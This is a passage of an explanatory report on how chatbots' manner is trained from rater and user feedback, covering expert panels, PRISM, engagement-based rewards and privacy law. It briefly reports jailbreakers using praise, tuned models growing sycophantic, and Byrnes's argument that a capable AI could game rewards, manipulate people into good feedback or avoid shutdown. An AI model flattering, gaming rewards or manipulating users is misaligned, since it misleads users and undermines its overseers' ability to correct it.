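They report the result as a "strength" between −1 and 1, which is Cohen's kappa (a standard measure of agreement beyond chance) multiplied by the share of pairs in which one reply could be said to show more of the trait. A positive strength means trainers tended to pick the reply with more of the trait, and a negative strength means they tended to reject it.

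The preference for longer replies had a strength of 0.37 in both samples of non-expert votes, and 0.30 and 0.32 in the two samples of expert votes. Given a pair in which one reply was clearly longer, non-experts would choose it 68% to 69% of the time and experts 65% to 66%. Experts also favoured structured formatting, formal language and bold or italic text slightly less on average than non-experts did, and they disliked concise replies slightly less. The two groups differed by no more than 0.06 on every other trait tested. Votes from either group would therefore push a chatbot in much the same direction, though non-experts' votes would have a slightly stronger effect.

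Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on simpler rules of thumb, such as "longer is better". That is plausible, but careless voting would also pull every strength towards zero, and the experts' averages are closer to zero on all five traits above. The figures alone are not enough to tell whether the experts judged more subtly or just less consistently. "Expert" here doesn't mean "therapist", since MultiPref is a general collection of chatbot comparisons.

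Specialists and lay people differ more visibly when they judge empathy. Kumar and colleagues had experts and crowdworkers annotate the same support conversations, then measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between crowdworkers and experts ranged from 0.1 to 0.63 across the components of empathy, with a median of 0.33. The crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 components.

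Personal differences in generosity like this can be large, but they mostly disappear when a company turns ratings into comparisons. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated advice from human and AI writers. The paper attributes 31.0% of the variation in emotional empathy scores to who was rating and 10.9% to which text they rated. For overall quality, the figures were 25.5% and 18.1%.

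People agree more when they compare replies directly. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports that users whose absolute ratings differed still generally scored an empathetic reply above neutral and non-empathetic replies to the same question.

Small expert panels are also hard to interpret, because an apparent difference between professions could easily come from differences between a few individuals. In *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information*, two psychiatrists scored the empathy of chatbots' replies, and two volunteers without medical training scored it from a user's point of view. Each pair had a third person to help settle disagreements.

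When two sets of replies differ a lot, the raters' profession seems to matter less. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes a 2023 study in which licensed clinicians compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 patient questions with physicians' answers. The clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. The review also covers a study in which 64 patients gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and physicians' answers 2.70. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the clinicians' comparison with a large online sample and also found higher ratings for the chatbot. However, the online participants gave higher empathy ratings to replies they believed a physician had written, whoever the real author was.

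These studies all measure how empathetic a reply is, but a company also has to decide how empathetic it should be. A psychiatrist and a generalist may agree that a reply is extremely soothing, but the psychiatrist may still reject it because the user needs to hear that their plan is dangerous. If specialists are worth their higher pay when training a chatbot's manner, it is probably because of judgements like this one, which a test of who can spot empathy would not measure.

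### Countries, groups and values

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of country and demographic group on a large scale. In late 2023 the researchers paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, £9 an hour to describe themselves and what they wanted from AI, and then to talk to chatbots. Some conversations were on any topic the participant liked, and others were about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what counts as a good reply, so the ratings reflect people's own tastes.

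Those tastes varied between groups. Compared with the overall ranking of the 21 models, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement may be due to chance, since the researchers found that rankings from samples of 100 people were very noisy.

PRISM's participants marked down phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", though not as heavily as outright refusals, and gave higher scores to replies that ended with a question. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare anonymous chatbots, slightly disfavoured replies that ended with a follow-up question, according to Findeis and colleagues. PRISM's participants also preferred more polite and less casual language than Arena's visitors did. PRISM's more varied participants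 may not explain this difference, because PRISM also steered people towards values and controversy. People from any background may want a more formal chatbot for a conversation about abortion than for help with a spreadsheet.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They drew panels of participants from the representative US and UK samples, let each panel pick its favourite model, and calculated how well that model suited various populations. In the US sample, panels of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the population less well than those picked by mixed panels. Panels of 100 white people picked models that suited the population as a whole at least as well as those picked by representative panels. But their choices left non-white participants worse off, which a company would miss if it checked only average satisfaction.

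Picking one of 21 finished models is cruder than training a new one, and it limits a panel to the manners those models already have.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found the same limit inside the training data. The team, mainly at Meta, had the polling firm YouGov recruit 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 everyday requests in a local language and chose between four replies. Two leaned towards opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3. The values came from two scales researchers use to compare societies. One runs from traditional and religious to secular and rational, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to one on self-expression.

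Preferences varied widely within each of the five countries. Most people were near the middle, but a substantial number preferred each combination of values. A company may therefore get less variety than it expects if it hires similar people in all five countries, and may get quite a lot by hiring carefully in just one.

The chatbots' replies varied much less than people's preferences. When 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies were on the secular and self-expressive side, and they covered only 41% of the participants' preferences. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users would like a reply that mentions their faith, and others would prefer to hear that healing takes time. If all four candidate replies say that healing takes time, a devout trainer has to vote for one of them, and the reward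 model learns nothing about what that trainer wanted. When the researchers drew four replies from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional reply.

To fix this, they asked one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%. They then trained models towards each set of values and compared them with the originals. Models trained on the usual replies won little more than half of the comparisons, while those trained on the more varied replies won around 70–90%. An AI judge cast the votes instead of a group of people, so the experiment shows what trainers could teach a chatbot that offered them a real choice, but not what a diverse group of trainers would teach it.

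The same researchers released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 trainers in the five countries, whom they paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the data shows which comparisons came from the same person. HH, an older public dataset, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people but doesn't separate them by person. Linking comparisons to people is useful because a company that knows which group each vote came from can give more weight to groups that make up a smaller share of its trainers than of its users. In the invented example, a company with 70% of its ratings but 30% of its users from A could reweight the ratings to match its users without hiring anyone.

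Whether to mention God is partly a matter of content, and someone's religion may have little to do with their preferences about tone, such as how many emojis they will tolerate. These results may therefore overstate how much people differ about tone alone.

### When the average leaves people out

Even when trainers perfectly match the users, a minority can have little say, because training amplifies the majority's preference. In PRISM's US sample, the most popular model was the first choice in only 45% of cases when it appeared with three others. Critics of averaging therefore argue that recruiting more minority trainers can record those trainers' preferences without changing what the chatbot does.

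One response is to train a separate reward model for each group and look for replies that no group scores badly. Suppose group A gives a warm reply 0.7 and a restrained one −0.7, while group B gives them −0.4 and 0.4. A third reply, with one warm sentence followed by plain advice, gets 0.3 from A and 0.2 from B. If A supplies 70% of the ratings, the warm reply has the highest average, at 0.37 against 0.27 for the third. A method that maximises the lowest group score, such as the MaxMin-RLHF that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, would choose the third reply, which seems like a sensible compromise because its lowest score is 0.2, compared with −0.4 for the warm reply.

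The groups' scores are hard to compare. Comparisons between replies determine only the differences between scores within each group, so somebody has to decide that A's 0.3 and B's 0.2 are on the same scale. Somebody also has to decide which groups count, because if the method protects every group equally, a very small group with unusual tastes can block a reply that almost everyone else likes.

Another response is to fit the chatbot to each person rather than look for one manner. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PRISM-X* with 530 of the original PRISM participants, about two years later. Each person talked to four versions of Meta's Llama side by side without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary model. Another had further training on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. A third had similar training but also learned a short code for each participant from that participant's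 own ratings. The fourth had no extra training but received a written description of the participant.

On opening replies, participants chose the individually tuned version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5%, the ordinary model 22.0% and the version with the written description 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the individually tuned version 5.8 points above the ordinary model on a 100-point scale and the pooled version 4.3 points above it, so individual tuning added only about 1.5 points. The gain could still be large for people with unusual tastes, who are the people the objection is about. The written description made replies less popular, mostly because it made them shorter and participants liked longer ones.

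Both tuned versions became more sycophantic and more inclined to act as the user's friend, by about half a point on ten-point scales. Personal tuning can therefore cater to a taste for flattery as well as to minority tastes. Participants found it much more acceptable for a company to use their ratings and stated preferences than to infer what they wanted from sources such as their chat history or psychological profile, with average scores of 74 and 53 out of 100.

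The remaining option is for people to agree on rules before anyone rates a reply. Anthropic tried a version of this in 2023, when it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Unlike an average of ratings, a rule can depend on the user. Devout and secular people might both accept "mention faith if the user has mentioned it first", even though they would vote differently on almost any single reply to a grieving stranger.

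People's rules don't always match their choices, however. When Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM participants in advance which qualities mattered to them, the answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a reply. Kirk and colleagues also caution that a group that deliberates together may reach different conclusions from people who answer individually. Trainers still have to apply the rules to particular replies, so their backgrounds could affect the result again.

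### Diversity as a selling point

Companies that sell training data are less cautious about the benefits of diversity. Rat Race Rebellion's *Part-Time — Side Gig — Remote AI Trainer* (2026), a job-board post, claims that Babel Audio's globally diverse participants ensure that AI can communicate more effectively with humans. Panels, which also supplies voice recordings, advertises more than 10,000 contributors and coverage of over 20 languages and 100 countries. Neither reports a measured effect on a chatbot. The size of Babel's workforce is also unclear. Highload puts it at more than 40,000, while Babel Audio's *English Conversation Specialist for AI Training (Remote)* claims over 400,000.

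It is easy to believe that recordings from 100 countries help a chatbot understand speech. A voice model trained on very little Scottish English, for example, will probably misinterpret Scottish speakers. It is much less obvious that the recordings make a chatbot more tactful, especially if the same company has screened all the speakers for the same kind of expressiveness.

Measuring the effect of trainers' backgrounds would take two groups of trainers, one varied and one uniform, who compare the same pairs of replies the same number of times. Researchers would train the same model separately on each group's choices, then have people from outside both groups talk to the two versions without knowing which was which. The same design would work for comparing therapists with generalists, and Inflection could have used it to find out what the therapists among Pi's teachers added. PRISM-X comes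 fairly close to this design, but both of its tuned versions learned from the same varied group, so their advantage over ordinary Llama could come from the extra training regardless of who supplied the ratings.

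## What users' behaviour reveals about a reply

The trainers a company hires may not resemble its users. Learning from the users avoids that problem and costs almost nothing per reply, because the company's servers already record much of what users do. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* that explicit feedback is often very informative but sparse. Developers therefore tend to rely on implicit signals, which are plentiful but much harder to interpret.

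### What each signal may mean

The table lists the main signals a chatbot company can log. Each has at least two plausible readings.

| Signal | A natural reading | A rival reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The reply pleased or annoyed the user | The user is rating the whole conversation, or the news the reply contained |
| Regenerating the reply | The first version was poor | The user liked it and wants a few more to choose from |
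| Copying the reply | The text was good enough to use | The user wants to show a friend how bad it was |
| Editing the reply | The changes show what was wrong with it | The user is adding facts the chatbot couldn't have known |
| Rephrasing the request | The reply missed the point | The user has only now worked out what they want |
| Thanks in the next message | The reply helped | The user is polite, or is ending the conversation |
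| A complaint in the next message | The reply was wrong or grating | The user is upset about the situation and not the reply |
| Abandoning the chat | The user gave up | The user got the answer, or the phone rang |
| A long session | The user is enjoying it | The user is confused, or has come to depend on the chatbot |
| Returning the next day | The user values the chatbot | The problem is still unsolved, or the user's employer pays for no other |

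The competing interpretations of rephrasing and abandonment come from *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (Wu, 2026). Wu says the ambiguity cannot be reduced without some independent check on what the user meant.

Most of these signals depend more on whether a reply was useful than on how it sounded. Both replies to the user with the scorched sauce gave the same advice. She would probably put her phone down and follow it whichever reply she got, so the log would show one message and no follow-up. A Project Lily reviewer would notice the difference in tone, but the user's behaviour would not reveal it.

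Edits are an exception, at least for some tasks. A user who deletes "I hope this email finds you well" from every draft gives fairly direct evidence about manner. But people edit text they plan to send to someone else, not sympathy a chatbot has just offered them, so edits are little help in the conversations where tact matters most.

Another problem with session length is that a chatbot's manner can change it directly. People tend to answer questions, so a chatbot that ends every reply with a question will have longer conversations, but the extra time doesn't show that users liked being asked.

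### Who clicks

A thumbs-up is less ambiguous than a long session, but very few users click one, and those who do are not a random sample. Suppose a chatbot replies to 1,000 users, pleasing 800 and displeasing 200. If 1% of the pleased users and 3% of the displeased ones click, the company gets 8 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down. Approval among those who click is 57%, although 80% of all the users were pleased.

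Collecting more clicks doesn't fix this. A million replies would produce about 8,000 thumbs-up and 6,000 thumbs-down, which is still 57% positive. The true odds that a reply pleases the user are 4 to 1, but displeased users are three times as likely to click, so the odds among clicks are a third of that, or 4 to 3. A company that knew the factor of three could correct for it. It could estimate the factor by asking a random sample of users to rate replies, but this interrupts people, and those who answer may be unusual too.

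If the company only wants to know which of two versions is better, the bias matters less, because the better one still scores higher as long as the factor is the same for both. But a change in manner can change the factor. Suppose a warmer version of the chatbot pleases as many people as before, but displeased users feel a bit mean giving a thumbs-down to something so friendly, and their click rate falls from 3% to 2%. The company now gets 8 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, so measured approval rises from 57% to 67%.

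People who click thumbs-down are also an unusual group, because they are annoyed enough to complain but haven't yet closed the app. From the click alone, the company has to guess whether they wanted a shorter reply, a different tone or a correct answer.

### Finding feedback in ordinary messages

A user who types "No, I wanted something less formal" has given both a verdict and a reason, without any prompting from the company. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, used a language model to find messages like this. They defined five types of feedback:

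- The user repeats or rephrases the request.
- The user points out an error and explains it ("No, I wanted...").
- The user points out an error without explaining it ("That's incorrect").
- The user asks for clarification that the reply should have included ("Are you sure?").
- The user praises or thanks the chatbot.

The researchers gave Mixtral 8x7B, an openly available model, these definitions and a whole conversation. They instructed it to copy out any passage that contained feedback and label its type. A short script then discarded any result whose passage did not appear in one of the user's messages or whose label was not one of the five. The script catches invented quotations but not real ones that the model misclassified.

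To test the method, one of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 different models. She removed those that were offensive or not in English, which left 223. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 pieces in all. The language model flagged 134 passages as feedback, but only 58 of them were correct, so it missed 43 of the 101 pieces and more than half of its flags were wrong. It also identified the type of feedback correctly in only 38 of the 58.

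Some of the mistakes are debatable. One user said they were interested in how the chatbot worked, received a general description and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model labelled this as a request for clarification, while the researcher thought it was a new question. People also disagree about what counts as feedback. When a second person relabelled some of the conversations, the kappa (agreement beyond chance) between the two people was 0.65.

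Don-Yehiya and colleagues then ran the method on all 334,319 conversations that were long enough to contain feedback and extracted 173,859 examples. If the error rate from the test holds, about 75,000 of these are genuine. Negative examples outnumbered positive ones by about 15 to 1. This ratio overstates users' dissatisfaction, because correcting a chatbot usually gets the user a better answer and thanking it doesn't. It is a more extreme form of the thumbs-down problem.

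Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled feedback in every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They took 75 from LMSYS, where many people come to compare models, and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. In WildChat, the user's second message contained feedback in 30 of the 34 conversations, and 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onwards did. The LMSYS rates are less useful because Liu and colleagues reused conversations in which the earlier team had already found feedback. The WildChat sample is small, and the definition of feedback counts almost any follow-up about something missing from the reply. Still, users in long conversations are probably reacting to the last reply most of the time.

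Finding those reactions automatically remained hard. Liu and colleagues wrote a better prompt, with worked examples, for OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model. On short excerpts that always ended in feedback, the model recognised 69% of the cases. On whole conversations it found only 36%, and 61% of what it flagged was right. Oddly, its reported accuracy on whole conversations was 41.6% at deciding whether a message contained feedback, but 55.4% at also deciding whether the feedback was positive or negative, which ought to be harder. Current models would presumably do better than either GPT-4o-mini or Mixtral. But the human labellers agreed on the exact type of feedback with a kappa of only 0.60, which limits how well any model can be shown to do.

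Even when a user's thanks are correctly identified, they don't always mean the reply was good. Liu and colleagues compared samples of 1,000 user requests that had led to praise, to complaints, or to neither in particular. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read some of them, they found users praising the chatbot for going along with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it out of its safety rules, and used praise as one of their techniques. A company that rewarded a chatbot for every reply users thanked it for would therefore reward some replies that should have been refusals. Fewer than 3% of the replies in any sample were refusals, so most complaints were about poor answers.

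### What a complaint is worth

Liu and colleagues tested whether a user's complaint about a reply helps a model write a better one. They used 1,000 exchanges containing complaints from each collection. GPT-4o-mini wrote one new reply from the original request alone and another after also reading the first reply and the complaint. On the LMSYS exchanges, a reward model rated the reply informed by the complaint as better only 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19% when it wasn't. Training models on the informed replies also had mixed results. Liu and colleagues conclude that feedback reveals a lot about users but is noisy as training data.

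The 19% is less serious than it looks, though the 48% is harder to discount. A reward model that isn't given the complaint scores the reply against a request the user has since corrected. If someone asks for a speech and then explains that it is for a funeral, the sombre second draft may well look like a strange answer to the original request.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the problem was the evaluation rather than the feedback. They planted four kinds of error in 500 good answers to difficult questions, making 2,000 faulty answers. In one example, they removed the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so that it deleted every account. Two models then tried to improve the answers with different amounts of help. A separate AI judge was given each error and checked whether the models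 had fixed it.

| Feedback the model received | Errors fixed by the small model (Qwen3-8B) | Errors fixed by the larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 86% |
| "Something is wrong" | 60% | 90% |
| What is wrong | 66% | 93% |
| How to fix it | 81% | 96% |

The second row is roughly equivalent to a thumbs-down. It helps, but a full explanation helps the small model about three times as much. This is a good reason to read users' messages as well as count their clicks.

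The researchers also ran the test on 1,000 real complaints. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 26% to 53% for the small model and from 70% to 89% for the larger one. They then took the cases where only the revision informed by feedback had fixed the problem, and asked an AI judge which revision was better without showing it the complaint. For the larger model's revisions, the judge chose the informed one 34% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that a judge tends to overlook the same errors that a similar model couldn't fix without feedback, and that changes of style sway it.

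The results from real conversations are shaky, though. The automatic check on whether a problem had been fixed agreed well with human annotators on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24). It also tested whether the revision addressed the complaint, which is easier for a model that has read the complaint. The planted errors are better evidence, but they concern facts, logic and code. When the researchers tried planting errors in creative writing, about 40% of the results weren't clearly wrong, so they left these out of their main analysis. Unambiguous errors of tone would also be hard to plant.

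Some complaints reflect only one person's taste, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. When preparing the data, the researchers had a model remove complaints that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, and only 47.9% were left. This step may matter more for manner than the headline results do. Complaints about tone are probably more personal than complaints about code, so an even smaller share of them would help a company decide how its chatbot should talk to everybody.

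### Learning one person's taste

A company could use the personal complaints to adapt the chatbot to the person who made them. Tone and style look like a promising place to start, because Xu and colleagues note that preferences about them are often stable from task to task, while interests and opinions vary more with the context. But users seldom state these preferences, so the chatbot has to infer them from scattered hints.

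*PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with 1,000 simulated users who have more than 20,000 preferences between them, most of which come out only in passing. For example, a user asks for help polishing an email that mentions where they like to eat. When the user later asks for something related, the model has to choose between four reasonable replies, one of which suits that user. GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

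The models did best when a user's tastes matched the stereotype for someone of their background. Averaged over the OpenAI models tested, accuracy was 48.9% for stereotypical preferences, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for preferences that went against the stereotype. So the models seem to have inferred preferences partly from the user's background as well as their behaviour. Such a chatbot might keep giving an elderly widow gentle, formal replies despite plenty of evidence that she likes dirty jokes. The models also confused other people's preferences with the user's. When the history included somebody else's preferences, as in a message the user had pasted in, accuracy fell to 17.5%, which is worse than guessing.

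The main limitation is that all of these users are fictional. GPT-5 wrote the conversations and questions and checked their quality. A preference counted as stereotypical if a model could guess the user's background from it, so the test partly measures how far a user departs from a language model's idea of a stereotype. Real people may be less consistent and give vaguer hints than invented ones. Most of the preferences also concern things like food, hobbies and travel, and learning that someone prefers teasing to sympathy may be easier or harder. Higher scores are possible, since a small model that Jiang and colleagues trained for the task reached 55.2%.

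A chatbot that has learned a preference correctly can still apply it at the wrong moment. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell when to ignore a remembered preference, such as a liking for music with a strong rhythm when the user asks for something to fall asleep to. People recognised an irrelevant preference 86% of the time, while four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, even when instructed to consider whether each preference applied. GPT-5 scored 12%. Language models generated these scenarios too, though people checked the final test set. A chatbot could make the same mistake with tone, for example by telling a joke after a cancer diagnosis because the user enjoyed jokes while planning a holiday.

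Wu proposes IRIS, a system that corrects its own description of the user. A language model reads recent interactions and notes apparent preferences, habits of phrasing, and events such as corrections or abandoned chats. From these notes it writes a short description, such as "prefers concise, action-oriented responses". It uses the description to predict what the user will do next, and when the prediction is wrong, it revises the part that seems responsible. The system limits how much the description can change at once so that a brief spell of unusual behaviour doesn't rewrite it.

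Wu's main test used 100 members of a Reddit forum where people judge who was in the wrong in a dispute, rather than chatbot users. IRIS built a description of each person from their other posts and comments, then predicted their verdict on a dispute it hadn't seen. The real verdicts were split evenly, so guessing would get 50%. IRIS got 61%, and the same language model with no information about the person got 58%. The difference of three people out of 100, in a single run, could easily be chance. In a smaller trial with six historical autobiographers, IRIS did worse at predicting what a person would say than a system that kept only their five or so most recent statements. Wu planned to test IRIS on real chatbot conversations, including those in PRISM, but has not yet done so.

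### What a company may lawfully collect

Human review and behavioural analysis both depend on access to people's conversations. Cox reports that OpenAI's setting for using chats to improve its models is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts and off for Enterprise, Business and Education accounts. Users can turn it off, but their earlier conversations can still be reviewed. Anthropic told 404 Media that humans review only the chats of users who have opted in.

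Before a Project Lily reviewer sees a conversation, a program called Privacy Filter tries to remove names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter can miss "uncommon identifying information or content with personal significance in context", particularly in short conversations. For example, a user who mentions she is the only midwife on a particular island has identified herself without giving her name. Reviewers also see a summary of the user's memories, which can include location information. In some conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they told it confidential. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor is analysing them.

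Behavioural analysis can be done without a person reading users' chats, since software can count rephrased requests or look for complaints. But it can cover every conversation, while a few hundred contractors can read only a tiny fraction of them. It can also produce a summary of a person's habits, like the descriptions IRIS writes, that is more revealing than any single chat. Wu warns that a company could use such a description to increase engagement or compliance against the user's interests. Wu recommends that companies delete the raw logs, keep only the description, and let users inspect, correct or erase it.

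In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether a company uses human trainers or behavioural analysis. It covers any information about an identifiable person, so removing the username doesn't exempt a conversation if someone is still recognisable from it. Clicks and return visits are also covered when the company can link them to an account, and using them to infer someone's preferences counts as "profiling".

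A company also needs a legal basis for using the data. Under the GDPR, consent requires a clear affirmative act, so a user who leaves a default setting on has not consented. The most likely alternative is "legitimate interests", for which the company must show that it needs the data and that the user's rights don't outweigh its interest. It is debatable whether improving a chatbot's tone passes that test, especially if ratings from paid volunteers would work nearly as well. Users can object to processing that relies on legitimate interests, and an objection applies to data the company already holds. An opt-out that covers only future conversations is therefore hard to reconcile with the GDPR, although OpenAI's arrangements for European users may differ from those Cox describes.

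Information about health, religion, politics and sex life gets stronger protection, and legitimate interests alone don't justify using it. This makes work on manner harder, because people often want tact when they discuss these subjects. Even when a user has agreed to share her chats, as the woman with the burnt sauce may have, they can contain information about people who never used the chatbot and haven't agreed, such as her in-laws.

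In December 2025, China's internet regulator published stricter draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft prohibited providers from training models on users' conversations without their separate consent, unless another law allowed it. Separate consent means agreeing to that particular use, not just accepting the general terms of service. The rules came into force in July 2026, and the final wording may differ from the draft.

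Consent requirements also affect what a company can learn. If people who talk to a chatbot about grief or illness are less willing to share their conversations, an opt-in rule will give the company plenty of data on requests about emails and spreadsheets but much less on the conversations where the wrong tone does the most harm.

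## Training a chatbot on what users do

Replacing trainers' ratings with behavioural data could save a company a lot of money. Meta trained a model on the heart emojis that users leave on its chatbot's replies, using 100,000 hearted replies. Paying Project Lily reviewers $50 an hour for the same number of judgements would cost $500,000, if they each reviewed ten replies an hour, which is a guess.

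Trainers also judge replies written for someone else, so they can only imagine how the woman with the scorched sauce felt about the reply she got. Her next message may show how she felt.

### Consequences instead of prejudgement

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading reinforcement learning researchers, make a more general argument against relying on human raters. They call the usual kind of reward "human prejudgement" because an expert rates what an AI system proposes before anyone has seen the result. A system that learns from such ratings can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate, so their understanding limits how well it can perform.

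Silver and Sutton want rewards that measure consequences. A fitness assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. Users' reports can also serve as rewards if they describe an effect, such as whether a cake was tasty or how much a headache hurts. Silver and Sutton expect such reports to lead to better help than an expert's judgement of the recipe or treatment in advance.

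Their best examples come from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a formal proof system. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go. A proof checker or the rules of chess can determine exactly whether a program has succeeded, but no comparable test exists for tact.

The argument is still somewhat persuasive when applied to how a chatbot talks. A trainer who reads a message from a grieving user will probably reward a reply full of condolences, but the user might get more from being asked what the dead person was like. If trainers consistently undervalue that question, the chatbot won't learn to ask it through RLHF, but it might if it is trained on users' responses.

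It is less clear which user responses count as consequences. The user in the cake example reports after eating the cake. If she puts a heart on the recipe before baking it, she is prejudging it too, and probably knows less about baking than an expert would. The difference between prejudging a reply and reporting its consequences is smaller when the reply is meant to comfort, because feeling comforted is part of the point. However, a heart still doesn't show whether the reply did her any good the next day.

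In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) objects that a sufficiently capable AI could raise any of these rewards in ways nobody wanted. If the reward depends on the steps a fitness tracker records, the AI could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on people's feedback, the AI could force or manipulate them into giving good feedback.

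As a partial safeguard, Silver and Sutton propose using users' satisfaction to adjust how the system combines its other rewards. On a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggested that a system that understood people's distress signals would change course when it started to upset them, though he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that an AI could game distress signals too. He thinks choosing more cleverly among rewards doesn't help if every available reward leads to dangerous behaviour.

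Sutton has questioned why people already fear AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes answers that the preprint itself reasons about future AIs' algorithms to predict what they will do, so others may predict the dangers in the same way. The preprint is more cautious than Sutton's remark, since it concedes that correcting a reward by trial and error does not guarantee perfect alignment.

Byrnes's argument is about future agents that learn almost everything through reinforcement learning and can plan ways to avoid being switched off. He thinks today's chatbots are different because they get most of their behaviour from human text. For now, he expects developers to manage by training a system, seeing what goes wrong and changing the reward. His objection is therefore much less alarming for work on how chatbots talk, but this procedure depends on somebody noticing what went wrong.

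### Rewarding a predicted signal

The simplest way to train on behaviour is to choose one signal, train a model to predict it, and use the prediction as the reward. This model replaces the reward model used in RLHF and learns from users' actions rather than trainers' choices.

An early version of this approach came from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with bots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, extracted labels from 50 million partial conversations. In the simplest scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. In a conversation with ten replies, the first nine were therefore labelled engaging and the last was not, even if the user stopped for a reason unrelated to the chat. The team also tried labels based on whether users had asked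 for a new reply or given a high star rating.

The chatbot itself didn't change. In the experiments with the simplest labels, it wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted engagement. Chai ran A/B tests comparing this setup with the same chatbot without the predictor. More data made the predictor more useful. Conversations became about 50% longer when the predictor was trained on 24 million examples, though part of that gain came from giving it more of the conversation as input. The best version lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of users who come back, by more than 30%.

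The study measured how real users behaved, and no trainer or AI judge checked the replies. The results concern how engaging the chatbot was, which is closer to how it talks than to how useful it is. Longer conversations are weak evidence that it improved, because the predictor was meant to lengthen them. The rise in retention is more informative, but it doesn't show whether users came back because they enjoyed the chatbot or because they depended on it.

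In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to Meta AI, a general-purpose chatbot. Its users can press and hold on a reply to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and do so for about one message in 1,000. The team preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because hearts were more closely linked to retention. When the share of replies a user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay, since someone who already likes the chatbot is likely both to leave hearts and to keep using it.

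The predictor was a small Llama model that read up to ten turns of conversation and estimated the probability, p, that the latest reply would get a heart. Its training used a simpler loss than the one for comparisons:

loss = −ln(p) if the reply got a heart, and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't

Using emojis to label replies doesn't require pairs of replies, so it suits a product where each user normally sees only one. Its weakness is that a delighted user who never uses emojis produces the same label as an offended one.

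Because hearts are rare, the team raised their share of the training data from 0.1% to 10%. The odds of a heart are therefore 1 to 9 in the training data but 1 to 999 in real use, so the predictor overstates the odds by a factor of 111. When it predicts that a reply has a 50% chance of getting a heart, the real chance is about 0.9%. The error does little harm because the order of the replies stays the same.

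Han and colleagues first tested the predictor on ten versions of Meta's chatbot that hadn't been optimised for hearts. Its average score for each version on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts during A/B tests. A company could use such a predictor to compare finished versions before release, which is part of what trainers do when they judge replies. Han and colleagues advise using it only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety, since it mainly captures a positive tone.

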